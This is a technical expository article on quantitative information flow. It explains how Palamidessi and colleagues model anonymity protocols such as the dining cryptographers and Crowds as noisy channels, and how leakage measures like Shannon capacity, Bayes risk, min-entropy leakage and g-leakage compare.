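# Catuscia Palamidessi and quantitative information flow: anonymity protocols as noisy channels

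## The dining cryptographers: a protocol described as a noisy channel

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret by watching a system run. The secret might be a password, a vote or the name of the person who sent a message, and the observer might see a reply on a screen, a published count or network traffic. Earlier researchers mostly asked whether any information escapes at all. The quantitative theory measures the amount, using units from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers in the field treat the system as a noisy channel, where a secret goes in, something visible comes out, and chance events in between make the connection less certain. Several of the field's standard worked examples are anonymity protocols, which let people send a message or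 perform an act without revealing who did it.

Catuscia Palamidessi was born in Tuscany in 1959 and took her doctorate at Pisa in 1988. She taught at Pisa, Genoa and Pennsylvania State University before moving in 2002 to Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where she leads the Comète team, which works on formal methods for security and privacy. In 2022 she won the joint grand prize of Inria and the French Academy of Sciences. She wrote the first papers on channels with Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, then at the same laboratory, and Prakash Panangaden of McGill University. Mário Alvim and Geoffrey Smith joined her in work on the later measures.

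### Why a yes-or-no test is too coarse

A cash machine that checks a four-digit code leaks a little information. Someone who types a wrong code rules out one of the 10,000 possibilities, which is worth about 0.00014 bits if all codes were equally likely. A test that allows no leaks would therefore reject every password check. It would also reject every election, because everyone learns something about the votes from the count.

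Much formal work on anonymity relied on a test that is too lax, the "principle of confusion", which a system passes if every user could have caused whatever the observer sees. Bhargava and Palamidessi (2005), in *Probabilistic Anonymity*, pointed out that this test only separates the possible from the impossible. A user who is responsible with probability close to 1, given the evidence, still counts as anonymous, provided that nobody else's probability drops to zero. An observer can detect such differences in probability by keeping statistics over many runs.

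Chatzikokolakis (2007), in *Probabilistic and Information-Theoretic Approaches to Anonymity*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Roberto Di Cosmo. Italian voters in the 1970s and 1980s could write down up to four preferred candidates of their party, in any order. A local boss would give each voter a different list with his own name at the top, then listen for the lists at the public count. A voter who disobeyed might go undetected if someone else happened to cast the same list. The voting system therefore passes a test that considers only what is possible, but such coincidences were so rare that the trick worked for two decades.

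### Secrets, observables and the channel matrix

Telling such cases apart requires probabilities, and Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Panangaden gave a general way of bringing them in with *Anonymity Protocols as Noisy Channels* (2008). Their 2006 conference paper of the same title had already proposed the converse of a channel's capacity as the degree of anonymity. The set A holds the secrets, for instance the users who might have sent a message, and the set O holds the observables, everything the attacker might see. Each run of the protocol has one secret a and one observable o. The channel matrix has a row for each secret and a column for each observable. The entry in row a and column o is p(o|a), the probability of that observable given that secret, so each row adds up to 1.

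The attacker knows the matrix, because the workings of a protocol are normally public. The attacker also has a prior, the probabilities p(a) that he gives to the secrets before the run. After seeing o he moves to the posterior, which Bayes' rule supplies:

p(a|o) = p(a) · p(o|a) / p(o), where p(o) = Σₐ p(a) · p(o|a).

Shannon entropy measures the attacker's average uncertainty about the secret, in bits:

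H(A) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Eight equally likely senders give 3 bits, and a sender whom the attacker already knows gives 0. The uncertainty that remains once the attacker has seen the observable, averaged over everything he might see, is the conditional entropy

H(A|O) = −Σₒ p(o) Σₐ p(a|o) log₂ p(a|o),

and the fall from one to the other is the mutual information:

I(A;O) = H(A) − H(A|O).

It can be as low as 0, when the observable is no help, and as high as H(A), when the observable settles the matter.

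Mutual information depends on the prior, and here Chatzikokolakis and his co-authors make the move on which the rest of their paper depends. The probability that secret a and observable o occur together splits into two factors:

p(a, o) = p(a) · p(o|a).

The first factor belongs to the users. Some people send messages all day and others almost never, and their habits change. The second belongs to the protocol and stays the same whoever is using it. A designer has control over the second factor only, and does not know who will turn up. An assessment of the protocol should therefore assume nothing about p(a), and the safe way to assume nothing is to take the worst case. So they define the loss of anonymity as the Shannon capacity of the channel, which is the largest mutual information over all priors:

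C = max I(A;O), with the maximum over every choice of p(a).

Roughly, a capacity of 1 bit means that an attacker who began with equally likely suspects can halve their number.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues admit that capacity may overstate the loss of anonymity when the analyst knows how the users behave. Ye Zhu and Riccardo Bettati had proposed a measure that uses mutual information for one given prior, and in that case it gives the exact loss. The argument for capacity is that analysts seldom know how users behave.

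### Three diners and three coins

David Chaum's dining cryptographers are a convenient first example because the whole matrix fits on a page. In *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum 1988), three cryptographers sit down to dinner and learn from their waiter that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. The payer is either one of the three or the US National Security Agency, which later authors replace with the diners' "master". The three want to find out whether the master paid, without identifying the payer if it was one of them.

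Each cryptographer tosses a coin behind the menu, where only he and his neighbour on the right can see it, so each sees his own coin and his left-hand neighbour's. Each then announces "agree" if the two coins match and "disagree" if they differ, except that a cryptographer who is paying announces the opposite of what he sees. An odd number of disagreements means that a cryptographer is paying, and an even number means that the master is. This works because each coin is used in exactly two comparisons, so honest announcements always contain an even number of disagreements, and one inverted announcement makes the number odd.

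Suppose the coins of cryptographers 1, 2 and 3 fall heads, heads, tails, and cryptographer 2 is paying. Cryptographer 1 sees tails and heads and says "disagree". Cryptographer 2 sees two heads but, as the payer, also says "disagree". Cryptographer 3 sees heads and tails and says "disagree". The three disagreements show that one of them paid. If the coin that cryptographers 1 and 2 share had fallen tails and cryptographer 1 were the payer, all three announcements would be the same. The same change works for any pair of neighbours, so with fair coins, any set of announcements showing that a cryptographer paid is equally likely whichever of the three it was.

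Chaum proved that when any number m of participants share secret coins in a connected network, every set of announcements with the right parity has probability 2^(1−m) (0.25 for three diners), whoever is responsible. The listener's posterior is therefore the same as his prior.

In the channel version there are four secrets: c₁, c₂ and c₃, for the cryptographer who pays, and "master", for the case where the master does. The attacker is an outsider who hears the announcements and sees no coins, so the observables are the eight strings of a for "agree" and d for "disagree". With fair coins the channel matrix is:

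| | daa | ada | aad | ddd | aaa | dda | dad | add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| master | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With coins that land heads with probability 0.7 it becomes:

| | daa | ada | aad | ddd | aaa | dda | dad | add |
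|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₃ | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| master | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If all three coins match, everyone sees a matching pair and only the payer says "disagree". This happens with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. Each of the other possible strings requires one particular coin to differ from the other two, which has probability 0.7² · 0.3 + 0.3² · 0.7 = 0.21. A lone "disagree" is therefore evidence that the person who said it paid. If the three were equally suspect beforehand, hearing "disagree, agree, agree" raises the first cryptographer's probability from 0.33 to 0.47 and lowers the others' to 0.27 each. Three disagreements still reveal nothing about who paid, because the probabilities in that column are equal.

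Both tables satisfy the principle of confusion, because their zeros are in the same places. Bhargava and Palamidessi had used this protocol to show that a nondeterministic test cannot distinguish a fair coin from a biased one.

### Discounting what the protocol is meant to reveal

Even with fair coins, the full matrix has a capacity of 1 bit. The listener always learns whether a cryptographer or the master paid, which gives one bit of information when the prior assigns each possibility a probability of one half. But the protocol is meant to reveal this, so it would be odd to count it as a defect.

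Chatzikokolakis and colleagues introduced conditional capacity to take such intended disclosures out of the account. Let R stand for the information that the protocol reveals by design. The measure then compares the attacker's uncertainty when he knows R with his uncertainty when he knows R and the observable as well:

I(A;O|R) = H(A|R) − H(A|R,O),

and the conditional capacity is the maximum of this over all priors. In an election the published count rules out every combination of votes that does not add up to it, so even a perfect shuffle of the ballots has a capacity above zero. Conditional capacity takes the count as known in advance and measures only what leaks besides, for example through a shuffle that favours some orders over others.

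R has two values, "a cryptographer paid" and "the master paid", and either the secret or the announcements alone determine which one holds. The matrix therefore consists of two blocks, with zeros everywhere else. For matrices of this shape, the authors prove that the conditional capacity is the largest of the capacities of the separate blocks. The master's block has a single row, so its capacity is 0. The conditional capacity is therefore that of the upper-left block, which has three rows and four columns.

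Most channels have no neat formula for capacity, and one has to approach it numerically, usually with the Arimoto–Blahut algorithm, which slows down as the number of secrets grows. Anonymity protocols tend to be easier, because all users follow the same instructions and the rows of the matrix are rearrangements of one another. The dinner block has one further peculiarity, the constant column ddd. The authors give the name "partially symmetric" to a matrix in which some columns are constant and the remaining columns, like the rows within them, are rearrangements of each other. For these they derive

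C = pₛ log₂(|Oₛ| / pₛ) − H(rₛ).

Here Oₛ is the set of non-constant columns, rₛ is the part of a row in those columns, pₛ is the sum of the entries of rₛ, and H(rₛ) is the entropy expression −Σ p log₂ p over those entries.

The derivation uses the symmetry of mutual information, which also equals H(O) − H(O|A). All rows contain the same numbers, so H(O|A) does not depend on the prior, and neither does the amount a constant column contributes to H(O). The prior can only affect how the remaining probability pₛ spreads over the other columns. H(O) is greatest when it spreads evenly, as it does under a uniform prior.

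For the dinner there are three non-constant columns, daa, ada and aad, and the sums are short:

- Fair coins: pₛ = 0.75, and C = 0.75 · log₂(3/0.75) − 1.5 = 0 bits.
- Heads with probability 0.7: pₛ = 0.37 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.79, and C = 1.5208 − 1.4764 ≈ 0.044 bits.
- Coins that always land heads: pₛ = 1, H(rₛ) = 0, and C = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which is all there is to know about which of three people paid.

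The loss grows slowly at first and then fast. Coins that land heads nine times in ten already cost about 0.61 bits.

A leak of 0.044 bits is nearly negligible for one dinner, but not if the same person pays repeatedly under the same protocol. The three rows of the 0.7 matrix all differ, and Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that in such a case an attacker who watches enough independent repetitions can identify the payer with an arbitrarily small probability of error.

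### Computing the matrix by machine

Three coins have only eight outcomes, so a reader can fill in the tables by hand, but larger protocols need software. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues wrote the dining cryptographers protocol in the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which explores every state a randomised system can reach and calculates the probability of reaching a given one. To get the entry p(o|a), they started the model in the state where a is the secret and had PRISM compute the probability of reaching a state where the cryptographers have announced o. The scripts behind these experiments, LIX's *Anonymity Model Generation*, generate the model for any pattern of neighbours, run PRISM for a series of values of the heads probability, calculate the capacity of each matrix and plot the curve.

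The protocol does not specify the order in which people toss and speak, or give probabilities for the possible orders. If the order affected the probabilities of the outcomes, the protocol would have no single matrix. PRISM's developers checked this for the fair-coin protocol by computing the smallest and largest probability of an outcome over all possible orders. For three cryptographers both are 0.25, and the two also coincide at every larger size they checked, up to fifteen cryptographers and a model of about 115 billion states. Other protocols may not have this property. Chatzikokolakis spends a third of his thesis on the problem that arises when whatever settles the order can depend on the hidden coin tosses, because the order itself may then reveal the secret even in an obviously sound protocol.

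### Zero capacity and strong anonymity

Capacity is zero exactly when all rows of the matrix are identical. This is because mutual information is zero only if the secret and the observable are independent, and independence under every prior requires p(o|a) to be the same for every a. Bhargava and Palamidessi's condition for perfect anonymity, which the 2008 paper calls strong probabilistic anonymity, is also that p(o|a) is the same for every a. One can also write the condition as p(a|o) = p(a), meaning that observing the run doesn't change the attacker's beliefs about the secret. Chaum stated his theorem in this form. Capacity therefore agrees with the older definition on when anonymity is perfect, but also measures degrees of imperfect anonymity, which the older definition did not.

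Similarly, zero conditional capacity means that the rows are identical within each group that the protocol reveals by design, though they may differ between groups. The dining cryptographers protocol with fair coins satisfies this, with the cryptographers as one group and the master as the other. So does Chaum's protocol on a disconnected network of coins, where a listener can tell only which connected piece contains the payer. Partial anonymity, a looser requirement, only limits the ratio between entries in the same column. For symmetric channels, it gives an upper bound on capacity.

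### Earlier measures of anonymity

Information theory had reached anonymity research some years before. The simplest measure in use was the size of the anonymity set, the number of people who might have sent the message. Serjantov and Danezis (2002), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, objected that this ignores how likely each of them is, and replaced it with a measure based on entropy. Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, arrived at nearly the same idea independently. They take the probabilities that an attacker assigns to the N possible senders after a particular attack, and divide the entropy by its maximum:

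d = H(X) / log₂ N.

The result, d, is 1 when all senders seem equally likely to the attacker and 0 when the attacker is certain. Two senders with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 give about 0.8, which the paper tentatively suggests as a minimum. For the dinner with the 0.7 coins, if all the cryptographers are equally suspected beforehand, d is about 0.96 after a lone "disagree" and exactly 1 after three.

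These measures describe what the attacker believes after an attack, whereas capacity describes what the protocol contributed to that belief. The two can differ. Díaz and colleagues assume that all users send equally often on average. If instead everyone at the table knows that one cryptographer pays three times out of four and the other two share the rest equally, d is only about 0.67, even though fair coins reveal nothing and the capacity is zero. In that case, d is more useful to a person who wants to know how exposed she is tonight, but it is a poor guide to whether the protocol needs fixing.

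Another awkward property of entropy is that it can rise after a single observation. In *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?*, Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007) set out to clear this up. An attacker who is 90% sure of one suspect may see something that makes two suspects equally likely, which raises his uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1. Conditional entropy is an average over all observations and never exceeds the entropy beforehand, so mutual information cannot be negative.

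Capacity entered the subject through work on covert channels. Moskowitz, Newman and colleagues (2003), in *Covert Channels and Anonymizing Networks*, imagined a malicious insider, Alice, whose messages leave a building through a relay that conceals who sent what. An eavesdropper, Eve, can only count the messages in each tick of a clock. Alice signals to her by sending or keeping quiet, and other people's traffic from the building acts as noise. Alice can pass 1 bit per tick when she is alone, and less as the other senders become more numerous or behave more evenly. Newman, Nalla and Moskowitz (2004), in *Anonymity and Covert Channels in Simple Timed Mix-firewalls*, let Eve distinguish between two recipients and found the same pattern. Alice's capacity was 1.58 bits per tick when she was alone. When the others behaved in the most obstructive way, it fell to about 0.92 with one other sender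 and 0.62 with two.

In that work, someone deliberately builds the channel from gaps in the protocol. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues instead treat the protocol itself as the channel, with the user's identity as the input. They credit Ira Moskowitz, Richard Newman and Paul Syverson with suggesting, also in 2003, that capacity could measure the worst-case loss of anonymity. They also repeat the trio's warning that capacity may be too strong a measure for comparing systems, since the holes in a system's anonymity need not behave like textbook memoryless channels.

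The warning is partly justified, because Shannon's capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit reliably, given many uses of the channel and a code agreed with the receiver. That description fits Alice much better than a cryptographer who pays for one dinner and hopes that nobody finds out. She worries that a listener will identify her from a single round. With the 0.7 coins and three equally likely suspects, his best guess is right 44% of the time, up from 33%, which is hard to tell from a figure of 0.044 bits.

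## Crowds: the chance that one guess identifies the sender

Crowds is a system for anonymous web browsing in which the members of a large group pass each request around at random before one of them delivers it. Reiter and Rubin, in *Crowds* (1998), named it after the idea of "blending into a crowd". Unlike dining cryptographers with fair coins, which can achieve perfect anonymity, Crowds cannot achieve it against its own members, so its designers had to decide how much anonymity is enough.

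The initiator, a user who wants a web page, picks a random member of the crowd, possibly himself, and forwards the request to that member. Whoever receives the request forwards it to another random member with probability q and delivers it to the server with probability 1 − q. A request passes through 1/(1 − q) forwarders on average, so a higher q makes browsing slower. Every member is equally likely to make the delivery, so the server learns nothing about the initiator.

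Corrupt members learn something about the initiator because they see who hands them a request. The initiator is always on the path of his own request, while other members may not be, so the user who hands it over is a natural suspect. The usual analysis assumes that a corrupt member keeps the request, since he gains nothing by passing it on, so corrupt members detect at most one honest user per request. In the channel, the secret is the initiator and the observable is the detected user.

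### Probable innocence

Reiter and Rubin aimed for a property they called probable innocence, which means that the initiator appears to the attacker no more likely to have originated the request than not. A crowd of m members, c of them corrupt, has this property if q is above 1/2 and

m ≥ q(c + 1) / (q − 1/2).

Their formal version requires p(o|a) ≤ 1/2 for every observable and user. In *Probable Innocence Revisited* (2006), Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi criticised this as a general definition. If each user emits one of two signals unique to that user, each with probability 1/2, the protocol satisfies the formula even though every signal identifies its sender. Halpern and O'Neill instead limited the posterior p(a|o) to 1/2. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "probable innocence", but no protocol can guarantee it against an attacker who was nearly sure beforehand. Chatzikokolakis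 and Palamidessi's definition compares the rows of the matrix, requiring p(o|a) ≤ (n − 1) · p(o|a′) for any two of the n honest users. The three definitions agree when everyone can send to everyone and all honest users are equally likely beforehand to be the sender.

In their 2008 paper, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues computed the Shannon capacity of three such crowds, each with 50 honest users and 10, 20 or 30 corrupt ones. At q = 0 the capacity is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, because only the initiator can hand a request to a corrupt member. The capacity falls as q rises. The three crowds reach probable innocence at different values of q, about 0.61, 0.71 and 0.82, but the capacity there is 1.84 bits in all three because their matrices are then identical. If the attacker detects someone, that person is the initiator with probability 1/2 and each of the other 49 honest users with probability 1/98.

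The attacker names the user he detected and is right 50% of the time, up from 2% before. If 1.84 bits meant that a list of 50 equally likely suspects had been halved 1.84 times, 14 would remain, and an attacker who picked one of them at random would be right only 7% of the time. The average uncertainty stays high because the half of the probability that isn't on the detected user is spread thinly over the other 49 people.

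### Bayes risk and its corner points

The attacker's own question is how often he will be wrong, and Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Panangaden, in *Probability of Error in Information-Hiding Protocols* (2007), made that the measure. A strategy for the attacker is a function that assigns a guess to each observable. The best one is the maximum a posteriori rule, which picks the secret with the largest posterior p(a|o) or, equivalently, the largest product p(o|a) · p(a). The probability of error under this rule is the Bayes risk:

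Pₑ = 1 − Σₒ maxₐ p(o|a) p(a).

Their example is a Crowds network of nine users on a three-by-three grid. The grid wraps round at the edges, and each user can send only to his four neighbours. User 5, in the centre, is corrupt, and q is 0.8. Only users 2, 4, 6 and 8 can hand him a request, so there are four observables. The authors computed the matrix with the model checker PRISM and rescaled each row to cover only the runs in which user 5 detects someone:

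| Initiator | detects 2 | detects 4 | detects 6 | detects 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Suppose that, given a detection, all eight honest users are equally likely to be the initiator. The largest entry in each of the four columns is 0.68, so the attacker guesses correctly with probability 4 · 0.68 / 8 = 0.34, compared with 0.125 without the observation, and the Bayes risk is 0.66. He always accuses the neighbour who handed him the request, so he never accuses users 1, 3, 7 or 9, who make up half of the suspects.

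The 2007 paper is mainly about how the risk varies with the prior. If the prior shifts slightly and the best guess for each observable stays the same, the same term is still the largest in each maximum in the formula, and Pₑ changes linearly. The slope changes only where two secrets tie as the best guess for some observable. The graph of Pₑ therefore consists of flat pieces. The height at any point on a piece is a weighted average of the heights at its corners, so the maximum lies at one of finitely many corners, which a computer can find by solving the equations for the ties.

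With two secrets this is easy to do by hand. The paper uses the channel with rows (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). If x is the prior probability of the first secret, the three observables leave the two secrets equally likely at x = 1/4, 3/5 and 2/3 respectively. At x = 3/5, the larger joint probabilities for the three observables are 3/10, 1/5 and 2/15, which add up to 19/30, so the risk is 11/30. This is the maximum, since the risk is 1/4 at x = 1/4, 1/3 at x = 2/3, and 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. The 2007 text gives the maximum as 3/10, which must be a slip, because it lists a larger value, 1/3, for the next corner. The uniform prior also gives a risk of only 1/3, so the attacker is not always worst off when the secrets are equally likely.

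Chatzikokolakis and colleagues used the corner points to sharpen known inequalities between Bayes risk and entropy. One of these, due to Santhi and Vardy, is

Pₑ ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(A|O)).

For the grid, they could multiply the right-hand side by 0.925. Such inequalities give an upper bound on the error. If little entropy remains, the attacker must guess well, but high remaining entropy does not guarantee that he guesses badly.

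The maximum Bayes risk describes the situation most favourable to the users. The minimum does not help in judging a protocol, because an attacker who already knows the sender has a risk of 0 whatever the protocol does. Isolating the protocol's contribution requires comparing the attacker's chances of identifying the sender before and after the observation.

### Repeated runs

A Crowds user may have to build a new path when a member of the old one disappears. A corrupt member could force a rebuild by dropping requests, though Crowds takes measures against this. Each new path gives the attacker another observation from the same row of the matrix, if the attacker can tell that the paths have the same source. The Crowds case study by PRISM's developers assumes this is possible. In the crowd of 50 at the threshold of probable innocence, detecting the same user on two paths raises that user's probability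 of being the initiator from 0.5 to 0.98. The two detections have probability (1/2)² if that user is the initiator, compared with (1/98)² if any particular other user is.

In general, let a be the true secret and a′ a rival. After n independent runs, the logarithm of the ratio between their posteriors, divided by n, approaches

D = Σₒ p(o|a) log₂ ( p(o|a) / p(o|a′) ).

The prior contributes log₂(p(a)/p(a′))/n, which tends to zero as n grows. D is the Kullback–Leibler distance between the two rows and is positive whenever they differ. The error therefore tends to zero for the biased coins and for the grid, since all rows differ in both. The attacker doesn't need to know the prior, because he can choose the secret that makes the observations most likely. Users with identical rows remain indistinguishable however many observations he makes. If he has narrowed the candidates to k users with the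 same row and has no prior reason to prefer one, he still errs with probability (k − 1)/k. Probable innocence permits the rows to differ, so it offers no protection in the long run.

### Smith's two programs

The mismatch between the number of bits leaked and the chance of a correct guess also arises outside anonymity protocols. Smith used it in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) to argue generally against measuring leaks by Shannon entropy and mutual information, which he described as the emerging consensus. He wanted a leakage figure in bits to be useful for bounding a threat, and the threat he chose was a correct guess of the secret in one try. He then compared two programs whose secret is a uniformly random number of 8k bits, with k at least 2. Program A outputs the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. Program B outputs the last k + 1 bits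 of the secret.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | about k + 0.169 | k + 1 |
| Remaining Shannon entropy (bits) | about 7k − 0.169 | 7k − 1 |
| Chance of a right guess | about 1/8 | 1/2^(7k−1) |

For a 32-bit secret, k is 4. About 27.8 bits of entropy remain after program A and 27 after program B, so by that measure B is slightly worse. But A reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while an attacker who has seen B's output has about a 1 in 134 million chance of guessing the secret in one try.

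Shannon entropy can be used to limit the chance of a correct guess, because Fano's inequality turns remaining entropy into a minimum probability of error. Smith showed that this bound is weak. For program B with a 32-bit secret, it gives a minimum error probability of about 0.81, when the true figure is above 0.99999999. Nobody can strengthen the inequality much, because program A nearly reaches the bound when k is large.

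Smith's replacement starts from the Bayes vulnerability, the probability that the best single guess is right. Before the observation it is V(A) = maxₐ p(a). Afterwards it is

V(A|O) = Σₒ maxₐ p(o|a) p(a),

which is 1 minus the Bayes risk, as Smith noted with credit to the 2007 paper. To get a figure in bits he took −log₂ of each vulnerability, which gives the min-entropy, one of a family of entropies introduced by Alfréd Rényi. The fall from one to the other is the min-entropy leakage:

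L = log₂ ( V(A|O) / V(A) ).

On this measure, program A leaks about 29 of the 32 bits and program B leaks 5. Researchers on anonymous mail relays had already used min-entropy to measure uncertainty about who is communicating, but Smith knew of no earlier use in quantitative information flow. Hamadou, Palamidessi and colleagues soon applied the idea to Crowds. *Probable innocence in the presence of independent knowledge* restates probable innocence in terms of vulnerability, for an attacker who knows something about individual users' habits.

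Smith acknowledged as a limitation that a program that always reveals everything except the last three bits has almost the same leakage as program A. An attacker with several guesses would prefer the program that hides only three bits. An attacker whose wrong guess sets off an alarm might prefer A, because he can tell when he has the secret and otherwise not guess. Separating these cases requires gain functions, which let the value of a guess vary.

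### The sum of the column maxima

Min-entropy leakage depends on the prior, so the argument for taking the worst case applies to it as well. The min-capacity is its largest value over all priors. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, found that it is easy to compute by adding up the largest entry in each column of the matrix and taking the logarithm. Smith and Ziyuan Meng discovered the same result independently.

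The proof needs only one inequality. No prior probability p(a) exceeds V(A), so for every observable

maxₐ p(o|a) p(a) ≤ V(A) · maxₐ p(o|a).

Summing over the observables and dividing by V(A) gives

V(A|O) / V(A) ≤ Σₒ maxₐ p(o|a).

Under a uniform prior, every p(a) equals V(A) and the two sides are equal. The uniform prior therefore always maximizes the ratio, which avoids the numerical search that Shannon capacity usually requires. The sum is 1, meaning no leakage, exactly when all rows are identical, so the same protocols are perfect under min-capacity and Shannon capacity.

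The grid's column maxima add up to 2.72, so its min-capacity is 1.44 bits. For the crowd of 50 at the threshold, the sum is 25 and the min-capacity is 4.64 bits, compared with a Shannon capacity of 1.84 bits. For the dinner with the 0.7 coins, the column maxima in the cryptographers' block are 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.21. They add up to 1.32, and the listener's chance of guessing correctly rises by that factor, from 1/3 to 0.44. The min-capacity is 0.40 bits, about nine times the Shannon capacity of 0.044 bits.

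The relative gap grows as the bias shrinks. With a heads probability of 0.6, the min-capacity is 0.11 bits and the Shannon capacity is only 0.003. Near fairness, halving the bias divides the min-capacity by about 4 and the Shannon capacity by about 16. A designer concerned about a single guess would therefore accept coins that are still too biased if he judged them by Shannon capacity.

### Ratio or difference

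A ratio can also make a small danger look large. The cash machine's check of a four-digit code raises the chance of a right guess from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which counts as a full bit of min-entropy leakage. Braun and colleagues proposed additive leakage as a second measure:

V(A|O) − V(A).

For the cash machine this is 0.0001. For the dinner with the 0.7 coins and three equally likely suspects it is 0.107.

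For any one prior, the ratio and the difference rank two systems in the same order, because both use the same V(A). Across all priors, two systems can have the same worst-case ratio but different worst-case differences. Braun and colleagues compared two programs whose secret is one of 2^k numbers. The first outputs the secret if it is 0 or 1, and otherwise outputs a random number from the rest of the range. The second outputs the secret with probability 3/2^k and otherwise a random wrong number. Both can at most triple the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. But the first can raise it from 1/3 to 1, when the attacker has narrowed the secret down to 0, 1 and one other number. The second never adds more than 2/2^k, which is about 0.002 for a ten-bit secret.

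As this example suggests, the prior that maximizes additive leakage need not be uniform over all secrets. Braun and colleagues proved that some prior that is uniform over a subset of the secrets, and assigns zero probability to the rest, always achieves this maximum, so an analyst needs to check only a finite number of priors.

### Malacaria's reply

In *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow*, Malacaria (2011) objected that Smith's contrast depends on a uniform prior, which is not part of either program's code. If the secret is instead never divisible by 8, program A always outputs 1 and reveals nothing, while program B still reveals the last k + 1 bits. B is then more dangerous than A, even when the attacker has only one guess.

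His general result concerns deterministic programs, which give exactly one output for each secret. Such a program divides the secrets into blocks, one for each output. If the blocks of program Q subdivide those of program P, then Q leaks at least as much as P under every prior, whether one measures leakage by Shannon entropy, by the chance of success in any given number of guesses or by the expected number of guesses. The converse also holds. If Q's blocks do not subdivide P's, some block of Q contains secrets for which P gives different outputs, and under a prior confined to that block Q reveals nothing while P reveals something. The measures can therefore disagree about two deterministic programs only when neither set of blocks subdivides the other, as with Smith's pair.

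This answers the suggestion that the measures rank programs in conflicting ways, but Smith's practical point still holds. Choosing between two programs that the theorem cannot rank requires a prior. If the secret is a randomly generated key, the uniform prior is correct, and program A will reveal the key one time in eight.

Shannon capacity works better than mutual information here. For a deterministic program, both Shannon capacity and min-capacity equal the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so both assign about 8k − 3 bits to program A and k + 1 to program B. Smith noticed that capacity coincides with his measure in this case and wondered whether this was an accident.

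The agreement does not hold for probabilistic systems, and the choice of prior cannot explain why, because the dinner's figures of 0.044 and 0.40 bits are both maxima over all priors. Braun and colleagues give another example with three secrets. One channel outputs the true secret with probability 2/3 and each of the other two with probability 1/6. The other channel also outputs the true secret with probability 2/3, but its wrong output for a given secret is always the same. The Shannon capacities are 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit, yet under a uniform prior both channels raise the chance of a right guess from 1/3 to 2/3.

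Malacaria's theorem does not cover noisy channels, because one secret can produce several observables and the secrets no longer fall into separate blocks. In *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (2010), McIver, Meinicke and Morgan constructed an ordering of probabilistic programs based on Bayes risk. Program A is at least as secure as program B only if replacing B with A inside a larger program never lowers the larger program's Bayes risk.

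## Two channels compared: how the value of a guess changes the leakage

The two channels that Braun and colleagues used to separate Shannon capacity from the chance of a right guess have three secrets and three observables each. Call them C and D:

| | C: o₁ | C: o₂ | C: o₃ | D: o₁ | D: o₂ | D: o₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
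| x₃ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

D has twice the Shannon capacity of C, although both double the chance of a right guess when the secrets are equally likely. An attacker who sees D output o₁ learns that the secret is not x₂. This information accounts for the higher capacity, but an attacker with only one guess would name x₁ even without ruling out x₂.

Whether D leaks more than C therefore depends on what the attacker can do with such knowledge. In 2012, Mário Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith introduced g-leakage, a measure that takes this into account.

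### Gain functions

Let x stand for the secret, as in most papers on g-leakage, and o for the observable. The analyst lists the guesses w that are open to the attacker and chooses a gain function g(w, x), which gives the worth of guess w when the secret is x. In the 2012 definition gains run from 0, for a worthless guess, to 1, for an ideal one. Before the observation, the attacker's best option is the guess with the highest expected gain. The prior g-vulnerability is that gain:

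V_g(X) = max_w Σₓ p(x) g(w, x).

Afterwards he can choose a different guess for each observable, which gives the posterior g-vulnerability:

V_g(X|O) = Σₒ max_w Σₓ p(x) p(o|x) g(w, x).

The g-leakage is the ratio of the adversary's best expected gain after seeing the channel's output to the best expected gain before seeing it, or the logarithm of that ratio. The additive g-leakage is the difference between the two gains. If the guesses are the secrets and only an exact guess has value, the formulas reduce to Smith's, so min-entropy leakage is a special case of g-leakage.

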